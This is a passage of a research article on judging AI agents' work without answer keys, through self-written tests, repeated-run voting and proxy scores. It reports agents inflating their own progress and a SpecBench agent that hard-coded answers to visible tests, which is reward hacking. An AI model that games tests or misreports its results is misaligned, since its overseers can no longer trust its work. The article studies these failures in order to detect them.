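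Reading the patch did not help the models separate successes from failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC columns are not statistically significant. In one example, the reviewer estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the agent would need the exact name of a browser setting that it could not look up. After reading a plausible patch, the reviewer raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

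Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made it less overconfident. On one task, the ordinary reviewer estimated that a one-line patch had an 85% chance of success, while the bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would drop the new field and estimated 25%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates almost equally for successful patches (11 points) and failed ones (12 points).

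Agents outside software repair are overconfident too. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, an agent declared its pipeline to be in a strong state without first comparing it with the method it was supposed to improve. The pipeline's average score was about 17, while the existing method's was 3,395.

### When the code and the test share a mistake

Running code should be a more reliable check, but a test also needs an expected answer, which the model usually supplies. Suppose an airline asks an agent to write a refund function that deducts a cancellation fee of "10% of the fare, but at least €30". The agent misreads "at least" as "at most". On a €240 fare, the correct fee is €30 and the refund is €210, but the agent's code charges €24 and refunds €216.

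The agent then writes a test. It calculates the expected refund from the same misreading and gets €216, so the test passes. The table shows the results of running this test on three versions of the function.

| Version of the function | Refund on €240 | Agent's test (expects €216) | Correct test (expects €210) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | €210 | Fails | Passes |
| Misread rule | €216 | Passes | Fails |
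| Misread rule, with 1% typed instead of 10% | €237.60 | Fails | Fails |

The test catches the typing error because the code differs from what the agent intended, but it cannot catch the misreading, because there the code does what the agent intended. More tests from the same agent would not help. For a €500 fare, the agent would expect €470 instead of €450, its code would return €470, and the test would pass.

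*Coding Triangle* (2025) found a similar pattern in programming problems. Models scored up to 40% higher on test cases they had written themselves than on the official ones. When the models wrote only the inputs and the expected outputs came from a correct solution, they scored at most 5% higher. This suggests that wrong expected outputs inflated the scores more than missing cases did, although the models also chose their inputs differently in the two conditions.

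Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tested whether a model's own faulty code influences its tests. They collected faulty programs from five models and had each model write tests both in the conversation where it had written the faulty program and in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those written from the description alone.

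Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept the faults that were hardest to expose. When the model could see the code, prompting it for step-by-step reasoning or self-verification did not close the gap. With the self-verification prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, yet detected fewer faults. Line coverage did not explain the difference, so neither the number of tests nor their coverage is a good measure of their value.

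*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measured the same link in real bug repairs, where one agent wrote both the fix and a test. The fix and the test were both wrong in 19.9% of cases, 1.87 times the rate expected if the errors were independent. Some of this excess may come from difficult bugs, which make both errors more likely even without a shared misreading. Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem by using the same faulty programs in both conditions.

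### Tests that accept too much or reject too much

A test used as a proxy for correctness can be too weak and accept wrong work, which raises the false-positive rate $f$, or it can be wrong and reject correct work, which lowers the sensitivity $s$.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* illustrates both with a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In some formulas, SymPy left out the brackets around a denominator such as $1/x$, so it printed $a/(1/x)$, which equals $ax$, as $a/1/x$, which equals $a/x$. The correct fix changed the faulty rule that decides when to add brackets. A plausible but wrong fix left that rule in place and simplified the formula first, so that it no longer needed brackets.

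A weak test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text, so it accepted both the correct fix and the wrong one. A wrong test expected the simplified formula, so it accepted the wrong fix and rejected the correct one. A sound test required the exact output, including the brackets.

These differences affect repairs as well as grading. The same paper gave generated tests to a repair agent based on GPT-5 mini. Strict tests raised the agent's success rate from 67.3% without tests to 75.8% with them. Weak tests left it at 69.5%, and wrong tests lowered it from 44.5% to 40.9%. The paper split strict tests from weak ones at the median, so the result does not show how common weak tests are.

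### The fail-then-pass screen

When an agent repairs a bug, there is a simple way to check the test too. A useful test should fail on the original code, which shows that it detects the bug, and pass after the fix. Researchers call this property fail-to-pass. *Echo* (2026) generates such tests and uses the usual benchmark definition, under which at least one generated test must go from failing to passing and none may fail after the fix.

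Benchmarks apply this criterion with the official fix, which a developer facing a new bug does not have. The developer can still check, without a label, that a test fails on the buggy code. But checking that it passes on fixed code requires a fix written by an agent, and mistakes in that fix can let wrong tests through. Suppose the airline's original function charged no fee and refunded the full €240. The agent's test, which expects €216, fails on the original function and passes on the fix based on the same misreading, so it gets through the screen.

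*DPIAgent* (2026) reduces the reliance on any one fix. Its agent diagnoses the bug and then writes a test, in separate phases with different tools. It does this for six wordings of the bug report, which produces six candidate tests, while another agent writes three candidate fixes. The method keeps the tests that fail before a fix and pass after it for at least one of the three, and ranks them by how many fixes make them pass. If no test qualifies, it keeps all six.

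The table gives the share of 433 bugs in SWT-Bench Verified for which the chosen test met the criterion with the official fix.

| Model | One test, no selection | Highest-ranked of six |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 86.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.0% | 81.4% |

An older method using GPT-4o scored 17.8% on the same benchmark, so models and methods together have improved greatly. The selection helps without using any official fixes. But it would reward a wrong test if the three fixes were based on the same misreading as the test. Voting over several runs has the same weakness.

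Success also depends heavily on the benchmark and the method. In *REAgent* (2026), 23% to 46% of generated tests were correct, compared with 13% for a plain prompt, and the tests helped agents repair bugs even though most were wrong. Official tests can also be faulty. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) had to discard Java tasks whose official tests did not go from failing to passing after the fix.

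The screen does little to catch weak tests. When the agent in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* wrote the fix and the test together, it left 166 bugs unsolved. In 80 of these, the test met the fail-to-pass criterion with the official fix, but the agent's wrong fix also passed it. To address this, the paper introduces CoHarden, in which the agent writes a test before changing any code. Once the agent has a fix, a model makes deliberately faulty variants of it. If any variants pass the current test but failed its previous version, the agent strengthens the test. CoHarden raised the agent's success rate by 8 points, to 69.4%. Because the variants are based on the agent's own fix, the method is better suited to exposing careless tests than misread requirements.

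### Running the tests on thousands of patches

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured how well generated tests tell correct patches from wrong ones. They collected 82,579 patches from many coding agents for 619 tasks and used the official tests to label each patch correct or wrong. Each task has about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones on average. They then had newer agents write tests for each task and ran those tests on every patch.

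| Model writing the tests | Meets fail-to-pass with the official fix | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Tasks with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |

The last column is a harsh measure, since a single error on more than 100 patches disqualifies the tests for a task. For comparing agents, $s - f$ is more useful. Even if every wrong patch that the tests did not reject counts as accepted, $s - f$ is about 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.53 for Claude Opus 5. By this measure Opus 5 writes the better tests, although GPT-5.6 Sol leads in the last column. (That lead is not statistically significant.)

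Some of the measured errors may be errors in the labels. The official tests for one bug in Caddy, a web server, check the order of network addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test did not. Its test also required an error message for an empty setting, which the official tests do not require. The bug report mentions neither requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol's test met the fail-to-pass criterion but rejected only 66% of the wrong patches and accepted 49% of the correct ones.

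A more serious limitation is that the patches came from a broad mix of agents. An agent that writes tests for its own patch may repeat the same misreadings in them, so its tests could accept more wrong patches than these figures suggest. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of the field, cites an experiment on two models' first patches. Among those that had passed generated tests, 50 of 229 (22%) from one model and 58 of 176 (33%) from the other failed the hidden official tests.

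If each version of an agent writes its own tests, an edit that makes those tests weaker will raise its pass rate. A fairer comparison would apply the same tests to both versions' work, using tests written from the task description before either version runs. These tests may still favour one version if they are based on a similar interpretation of the task, but neither version can raise its score by writing weaker tests.

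### Do agents that write more tests succeed more often?

A trace shows whether an agent wrote and ran tests, but this may be a poor sign of quality, because models that write tests more often do not necessarily solve more tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using the same simple scaffold for each. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote new test files in 97.6% of its runs and solved 63.4% of the tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 74.4%, and wrote new test files in 83.6% of its runs.

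The test results were hardly more informative. In runs with test files, the commands that ran those files ended with an error 19.8% of the time on solved tasks and 21.3% on unsolved ones, and the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that the files mostly print values instead of checking them. On solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and five assertions, which stop the program with an error if a condition is false. A printed value comes from outside the model, but the agent has to judge whether it is right, and the command ends without an error either way.

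Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts, asking two of the models to write tests and two others not to. Each model's number of solved tasks changed by 0 to 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was significant. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks with each prompt, but 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 from solved to unsolved. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and used 49% fewer input tokens.

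This does not show that testing is useless, because the agents could still run a project's existing tests, and the confidence interval for Kimi includes a loss of more than 6 points.

### Agent loops that mistake stagnation for progress

Self-assessment matters more when an agent works in a loop and each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. Park and Choi studied this with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. A program simulated the visitors and calculated their chance of signing up from the text length, page size, number of steps, and whether the page had a clear button. The agent could not access this program or its records.

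In each of six cycles, the agent proposed a change and an evaluator accepted it or restored the previous version. Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three repetitions each:

- Self-report accepted a change if the agent edited the site and explained why this was an improvement.
- A judge, using a stronger model than the agent, read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the number of signups. Its prompt told it to reject by default.
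- An external check accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

The agent said that its change was an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, signups stayed the same or fell.

| Evaluator | Accepted per six cycles | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
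| External check | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All three loops started at about 33 signups, so even the one that relied on self-reports improved the site overall. The losses came after the obvious improvements. In one run, removing steps and adding a clear button raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added a claim about the site's popularity, an email form and a customer's testimonial. Each addition sounded sensible, but together they lowered signups to 91. The loop recorded six improvements.

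The published rates imply that the judge accepted five of eight helpful changes and four of ten unhelpful ones, so $s - f$ was only about 0.23. Self-report accepted every change, so its $s - f$ was zero.

In a second task, the agent had to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as the presence of an email field. The judge accepted no unhelpful changes, while half of the changes accepted on self-report were unhelpful. This supports Park and Choi's view that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked the relevant information. Self-report failed on both tasks because it involved no checking.

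The external check helped mainly by blocking harmful changes. When the agent saw only whether a change was accepted, and not how many signups the site had gained or lost, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback.

These results come from a small pilot. The external check's error rate was necessarily 0%, because it used the same signup count that defined success. Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors responded, and with other settings the agent's later changes might have helped. They also changed the definition of an error. Their original plan counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three evaluators had a 0% error rate on the first task. The revised definition, which also counts harmful changes, is more sensible, but changing it makes the study exploratory.

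Park and Choi had seen a similar pattern in a real web service, where an agent ran for 61 cycles over six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. After the operators added an external check, the agent moved from writing analyses to releasing changes in the next cycles. This was a single deployment with no comparison group.

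An external measure can also be too narrow. In the simulation, removing email verification raised signups, so the external check accepted the change. The judge had rejected the same kind of change because it would add unverified accounts, and a real company might well have agreed with the judge.

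## Does agreement between repeated runs mean the answer is right?

A developer without an answer key can have the agent attempt the same task several times and compare the results. If four of five runs refund a customer €210 and the fifth refunds €216, the four matching runs are some evidence for €210. The strength of that evidence depends on why they match. All five runs use the same model, scaffold and instructions, so an agent that misreads the cancellation fee once may misread it every time.

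### From repeated runs to a score

The developer runs the agent $n$ times on a task, groups the runs that have equivalent results, and uses the largest group's result as the pseudo-label. A run passes if it matches the pseudo-label. In the refund example, four of the five runs pass, so the task scores 80%. The scaffold's score is the average over all tasks. Because the pseudo-label comes from the runs, this score measures consistency. Treating it as a success rate requires a separate argument that the majority is usually right.

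Some methods measure how spread out the answers are instead. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AERO*, describe a training method in which one language model writes problems, answers each of them 16 times and learns from the results. They compute the normalised entropy of the answers,

$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{j} P_j \log_2 P_j$$

where $P_j$ is the share of runs that gave answer $j$. The score is 0 if all the runs agree and 1 if no two do. Gao and colleagues treat a problem as mastered if it scores below 0.3. But when 16 runs split evenly between two answers, the score is only 0.25, so this rule counts the problem as mastered even though at least half of the runs are wrong. The share of the largest group, 50%, makes the doubt easier to see.

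### When do two runs count as the same?

Grouping is simplest for short answers such as numbers. AERO uses a language model to check whether two expressions are equivalent. It compares each new answer with one representative of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. It puts all answers it cannot read in one separate group.

Code changes are harder to group. Two patches that look different can behave identically, while a one-character difference can change what a program does. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always do the same thing. In practice, developers run both programs on sample inputs and compare the outputs, which can miss differences that appear only on other inputs.

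When runs involve many actions, it is usually better to compare their final states than their actions, because the customer is unaffected by whether the agent looks up the booking or the refund policy first. The developer still has to decide which differences in the final state matter. If transaction numbers and timestamps count, no two runs will match. A comparison of only the booking's status would miss the difference between a single refund and a double refund, because both appear as "refunded". Each run also needs a fresh copy of the database, or the second run would start with the refund already paid.

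Some tasks have several acceptable results. A customer who wants any morning flight to Rome could be happy with either of two bookings, so disagreement between runs would not be a sign of failure.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose a task has only two possible outcomes and each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is right if at least three of them are:

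$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer is more common. When single runs are right 40% of the time, adding runs makes the majority worse.

The gains in the lower half of the table depend on the runs being independent. If all five runs make the same mistakes, the majority is right as often as a single run, which is 60% of the time in the third row. If the runs all succeed or all fail together on half of the tasks and are independent on the rest, the majority is right 64% of the time.

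Voting can lower accuracy even when the agent's average success rate is above 50%, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of its runs on half of the tasks and in 30% on the other half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote over five runs is right on 99% of the easy tasks but only 16% of the hard ones, which lowers overall accuracy to about 58%. The pseudo-labels are also least accurate on the hard tasks, where a developer needs them most.

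When a task has many possible answers, the right answer can win a vote among runs without a majority, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. If 40% of runs give the right answer and no wrong answer exceeds 10%, the right answer wins given enough runs. It loses if 45% of runs make the same mistake.

With few runs, a pseudo-label also depends on chance. In the 60% example with five runs, a correct run ends up in the minority 18% of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, showed this effect by placing the same responses to a problem in 100 random groups of 16. Under four group-based scoring rules, the same response, whether correct or incorrect, could gain credit in one group and lose it in another. They therefore average a response's score over many possible groups. This removes the effect of random grouping,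 but if a wrong answer is the most common one, averaging favors it more reliably.

### Why more similar runs score higher

A developer can make an agent more consistent without making it more accurate. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, often does this. A worked example in the prompt can do the same if every run copies it.

The table compares three hypothetical scaffolds on tasks with two possible answers, with five runs per task. Each run of scaffold A has an independent 60% chance of being right on every task. Scaffolds B and C always repeat their first answer to a task.

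| Scaffold | Single runs that are right | Average agreement with the majority | Majorities that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, varied runs | 60% | 70% | 68% |
| B, identical runs | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| C, identical runs | 50% | 100% | 50% |

B's agreement score is 30 points higher than A's, although their single runs are equally accurate. C scores as high as B, although C is worse. For A, 82% of correct runs match the majority (the sensitivity), as do 52% of wrong runs (the false-positive rate). For B and C, both rates are 100%, because every wrong run agrees with four others that are wrong in the same way. The scaffold itself changes these rates, so agreement scores are not comparable across scaffolds.

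Low agreement is more informative than high agreement. If a task has exactly one right result, all the runs that reach it agree with each other, so they cannot outnumber the largest group of agreeing runs. A scaffold's true success rate on such tasks therefore cannot exceed its average agreement. A scaffold with 55% agreement succeeds in at most 55% of those runs, while one with 100% agreement could have any success rate.

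### Building tools without labels

Voting can work well in favourable conditions. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon agent that diagnoses alarms on warehouse loading docks. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 decision points, such as whether a measurement exceeds a threshold. Each needs a verdict of true, false or "no data". The agent used to write new code for each decision during every alarm. In the new system, a model writes one reusable program per decision in advance.

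The deployed version tests and repairs these programs against labeled cases. Kujanpää and colleagues also tried a version without labels, which works as follows for each decision:

1. Agents investigate three sampled cases, one each, by querying the data and reaching a verdict.
2. An LLM judge discards investigations that do not follow the written procedure.
3. A model writes ten candidate programs from the remaining investigations and runs each of them on the three cases.
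4. The verdicts of the programs and the remaining investigations count as votes, and the majority verdict becomes the pseudo-label for each case.
5. Programs that match every pseudo-label and pass a code review by an LLM judge stay unchanged. The others go back for a short diagnosis and a rewrite, after which the system takes a new vote. This continues for five rounds.
6. The system selects the program that matches the most pseudo-labels. The code review decides ties, and if that fails the shorter program wins.

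Comparing programs by their verdicts avoids having to decide whether two pieces of code are equivalent, but three cases can reveal only a few of the differences between them.

Kujanpää and colleagues then tested the selected programs on separate labeled cases, 100 to 200 per decision. A program passed only if it got every case right. 91.6% of the programs passed when the system had no labels, compared with 94.5% when it had the full labeled set. Using one candidate instead of ten lowered the pass rate by 8.6 points, more than removing any other step. Ten candidates improve the vote, but they also give the system more programs to choose from, and the experiment does not separate the two benefits.

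The label-free version reached 99.1% after the written procedure was clarified. But Kujanpää and colleagues had also replaced the model that wrote the programs, GLM-4.7, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the clearer wording. The version with labels gives a cleaner comparison because it used Claude Opus throughout. Extra labeled cases raised its pass rate from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clarifying the procedure raised it further to 99.9%.

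The unclear passage concerned how to average the load on a conveyor belt before reducing staff. The procedure called for a five-minute average for each section of the belt, ending at that section's latest reading, and excluded readings more than ten minutes old. One program implemented this almost correctly but failed six labeled cases because of an error at the start of the window. After two rounds of repair, it averaged over the full ten minutes and failed fewer cases, but it no longer followed the procedure. Repair can go wrong in this way even with trusted labels, so it can also do so with voted labels.

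For another decision, the right verdict was "true" when there were no violations, but models consistently wrote programs that required at least one. Ten programs with that condition would have outvoted a correct investigation. In the labeled version, an example marked as wrong led the model to drop the condition.

Such shared mistakes were evidently uncommon here. The answers were short, the procedure was mostly explicit, and the models could inspect real data. In the labeled version, 38 of the 44 decisions produced a perfect program in all 30 repetitions. Most votes are right to begin with under these conditions, which a customer's vague request may not provide.

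The finished programs also made the agent's runs more alike, and in this case accuracy improved, from 98.3% to 99.2% on 1,500 past alarms with one of the deployed models. This was partly because the programs removed random errors in newly written code. But repeatability did not protect the programs against changes in the data. One data service switched from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. A program rerun on such data returns the same verdict every time, so reruns would not reveal the problem. Kujanpää and colleagues found it because a monitoring agent noticed the shift in the values.

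### What happens when pseudo-labels are reused

The tool-making system used its votes to build a fixed set of programs. In self-training, a model learns from pseudo-labels, then produces new ones and learns from those, so an early mistake can spread.

Gao and colleagues measured label quality over five rounds of AERO with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared majority voting with AERO's method, which has the model solve the problem again once for each of its two most common answers, after telling it that the answer is wrong. AERO accepts a label only if both new attempts reach the same answer.

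| Round | Majority vote correct | AERO's method correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 72.3% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| 4 | 43.3% | 61.0% |
| 5 | 35.1% | 50.9% |

"Correct" here means that the label matched the answer of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the problems becoming harder each round, which happened because AERO rewards the model for writing problems on which its answers moderately disagree. The table is therefore good evidence that majority votes are unreliable on hard problems, but weaker evidence that learning from bad labels made the model worse. When they trained the model on majority votes instead, its best average benchmark score was 46.9%, still slightly above the untrained model's 45.7% but below the 48.5% with AERO's own labels.

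In *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), one model writes mathematics questions and another learns from the majority answers. In a basic version, the majority of 12 responses was right on 83% of 200 questions after the first round and 65% by the fifth, judged against reference answers that people had verified. The full method also records recurring mistakes to guide new questions, and it discards questions on which the leading answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up, so a 6–4 lead is not enough.

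On the same fifth-round questions, the majority answer from the model trained with the full method was correct 75% of the time. Harder questions cannot explain this 10-point difference, so how a model learns from its pseudo-labels affects the quality of later ones.

#### When the question-writer and the solver share errors

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a similar loop for search agents in *False Frontiers*. A proposer agent reads a document and writes a question with an answer, and a solver agent tries to answer the question by searching. The solver learns to match the proposer's answers, and the proposer earns a reward when some but not all of the solver's five attempts match.

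As a result, the two agents increasingly but unintentionally agree on the same wrong answer, which Chen and colleagues call "co-cheating." With a 4-billion-parameter model, this happened in 0.4% of the evaluated pairs of answers in the first round and 6.1% by the third. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 0.3% to 8.8%.

In one tested remedy, the same model answered each question three times with the document and three times without it, and the system kept the question only if the two majority answers agreed. A second, called CrossFit, splits the documents into two halves. A solver that has learned only from one half scores the questions written from the other, so it cannot repeat an error it learned from the same document.

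| Model size and method | Solver matches the label | Solver is correct | Both share a wrong answer | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard loop | 71.0% | 66.9% | 6.1% | 40.0% |
| 4B, majority checks | 74.5% | 70.8% | 5.7% | 40.7% |
| 4B, CrossFit | 67.9% | 68.6% | 3.0% | 48.8% |
| 9B, standard loop | 75.2% | 68.9% | 8.8% | 42.8% |
| 9B, majority checks | 78.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% | 43.6% |
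| 9B, CrossFit | 70.9% | 71.2% | 3.7% | 51.2% |

The first three columns come from the third round of training, and the last from 1,325 separate questions with known answers. At both sizes, a developer ranking the versions by agreement would have put CrossFit last, although it had the best benchmark score by about 8 points. The versions wrote different training questions, so only the benchmark compares them on the same tasks.

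In the standard 4B loop, agreement is higher than accuracy because shared wrong answers (6.1%) outnumber correct answers rejected due to a wrong label (2.0%).

The majority checks used six extra answers per question but helped little, which supports the view that more votes from the same model do not provide independent evidence. Using a separate solver was not enough either. Chen and colleagues had different solvers score the same 3,000 saved questions, and a solver that had learned from the same documents still shared wrong answers with the 4B model in 6.4% of cases. Excluding those documents reduced this to 0.4%.

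GPT-6 Astra, not people, judged which answers were correct for these figures, and it left about 14% of cases unresolved. CrossFit also cannot remove errors that both solvers had before the experiment.

### What carries over to choosing a scaffold

All three experiments change a model's parameters. When a developer changes only the scaffold, a wrong pseudo-label can't change the model, so there is no reason to expect the same decline from round to round. However, the errors that the model makes from the start still carry over, as does the weakness of voting on hard tasks. That weakness matters because two versions that both solve the easy tasks differ mainly on the hard ones.

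A feedback loop can still arise if the scaffold stores its own results. Suppose an agent saves the majority answer to each refund case as an example for later runs. If the first majority misread the fee rule, later runs will see the mistake in their prompts and repeat it more often, which raises the agreement score. Testing the scaffold on cases unrelated to the saved examples reduces this effect, much as CrossFit does by separating documents.

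Pooling the runs of both versions to create a shared answer key can also mislead, because the more consistent version can outvote the more accurate one. Suppose version A is right in 60% of its runs on a task with two possible answers, while version B is always wrong. With five runs each, the right answer can at best tie, and this happens only when all of A's runs are right, about 8% of the time. Otherwise B's wrong answer wins the vote, and A's correct runs count as failures.

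Pseudo-labels are safer when they come from runs of a third system that uses a different model and has no access to either version's stored examples. That system can still make the same mistakes as A or B, but neither version can improve its score just by agreeing with itself. Disagreement between runs still helps developers find faults in a scaffold by showing them which tasks to examine first.

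## What happens when candidates are selected or trained to raise the proxy?

In a long search, the proxy both ranks finished versions and shapes new ones. Each new version builds on an earlier one that scored well, so a small error in the proxy can grow.

### When a rising score is over-optimisation

A search over-optimises when it moves from a scaffold $h$ to another, $h'$, that has a higher proxy score $\hat{S}$ but no higher true value $V$:

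$$\hat{S}(h') > \hat{S}(h) \quad \text{while} \quad V(h') \le V(h).$$

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt change in a production system that raised an LLM judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same, so the change over-optimised the judge's score without changing true success.

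The proxy score can rise without a rise in true success only if the search changed one of the proxy's error rates or chance raised the measured score. A large proxy error alone does not cause this, because the better version still scores higher when the error rates are constant.

When many candidates are compared, the best score is likely to be partly luck, an effect called the winner's curse. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) had agents write programs that find patterns in DNA and compared many ways of organising the search. The best score on the final benchmark, 0.882, came from one run of an evolutionary search with some extra framing text in the prompt. Two more runs of the same set-up produced programs that scored 0.805 and 0.702. The first program may well be good, but a developer who adopted the set-up expecting similar scores would have been disappointed.

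A proxy can also track true success among ordinary candidates but stop doing so among those that score highest on it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build whole programs, including a database. One agent's database passed every test that used one feature at a time, such as joining two tables or grouping rows, but only 35% of the tests that combined features. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. Nothing suggests that it was trying to game the tests. Passing more single-feature tests is a reasonable sign of progress in a half-built database, but passing all of them does not show that the features work together.

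Finally, the agent may exploit the scorer, which is reward hacking in the narrow sense. In another SpecBench task, an agent asked to build a compiler instead submitted a program that recognised the visible test inputs and returned stored answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

### A falling benchmark score behind a rising proxy

Smith examines a single search in which agents optimized programs against a proxy made of 15 synthetic datasets. Smith later scored the programs on a fuller benchmark of 53 real datasets, each for one DNA-binding protein. The benchmark score is an AUROC, which measures how well the pattern a program finds separates DNA that the protein binds from other DNA.

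In one run, the program's score on the full benchmark rose from 0.816 near the start to 0.844 in the middle, then fell to 0.699 at the end. The proxy kept improving and reached 1.019 (its scale can exceed 1). The first half was ordinary progress, since both scores rose, but the second half was over-optimisation and left the program worse than it was at the start.

This was the steepest collapse in the study, so it shows how bad the problem can get more than how common it is. But the proxy was also a poor guide to which approach worked best:

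| Approach | Average proxy score | Best program on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts with a minimal prompt | 0.890 | 0.874 |
| Repeated attempts with a full "scientific method" scaffold | 0.794 | 0.877 |
| Best of 15 separate attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 |

The scaffold required the agent to write down hypotheses, predictions and explanations of its results. It scored nearly 0.1 worse than the minimal prompt on the proxy, but the three approaches were within 0.004 of each other on the full benchmark. The last column gives only the best of many programs from each approach, so their average programs may have differed in quality. The minimal prompt's one clear advantage was that it used about 7 million tokens per run, compared with 111 million for the scaffold.

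#### Choosing without iterating

The proxy can mislead even without a loop in which an agent keeps revising its program to raise its proxy score. Smith tested this with two collections of single attempts, made by agents that never saw a score. Across most of these programs, proxy and full benchmark scores rose together, but the relationship broke down above a proxy score of about 0.87. Of the 114 programs in the first collection, the one with the highest proxy score did very badly on the full benchmark.

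Taking more attempts and keeping the one with the highest proxy score then makes the outcome worse. A random sample of 15 of the 114 programs includes the bad one 13% of the time, and a sample of all 114 always does. Whenever the bad program is included, the proxy selects it, so the full-benchmark score of the selected program fell as the number of attempts grew. In the second collection, which had no such program, the score levelled off without falling. Selection alone can therefore cause the failure, but the evidence depends on one bad program.

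More generally, suppose that an agent produces some exploit in a share $\varepsilon$ of its attempts. The chance that $n$ attempts include it at least once is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the exploit has a 1% chance of appearing in ten attempts and a 63% chance of appearing in a thousand. Wahi points out that selection can return only what the agent already produces, so it is unlikely to return a rare exploit unless $n$ is large. Training the model or rewriting its prompt can raise $\varepsilon$ itself, and the exploit then affects later tasks too. The DNA study is consistent with this difference, since no single attempt scored above 0.869 on the proxy, while the highest scores from repeated revision were around 1.

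Smith worked alone, with one model and one scientific problem. A proxy built from more varied datasets might have held up for longer.

### Visible tests and hidden tests

Developers often give a coding agent a set of tests and let it work until they pass. SpecBench measures what this leaves out, using 30 programming tasks that range from a small text parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. Hidden tests then combine the same features as a user might. The gap is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one:

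$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

(Here $s$ is a pass rate, not a sensitivity.) The specification covers everything the hidden tests check, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler, earlier version in a search | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| C compiler, version that the search selected | 97% | 0% | 97 |
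| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler built elsewhere by Claude under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The first two rows come from a single search. The earlier version was a real compiler with 7,900 lines of code, and the later one was the program with stored answers. The search selected the later version because its visible score was higher. The visible pass rate rose by 44 points while the hidden pass rate fell by 43, which is over-optimisation by the definition above.

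Across about 2,000 runs, almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. A developer comparing two of these agents by visible tests would have seen almost no difference, even where one was clearly better.

#### Longer programs

The gap tends to be larger on tasks that need longer programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. On tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

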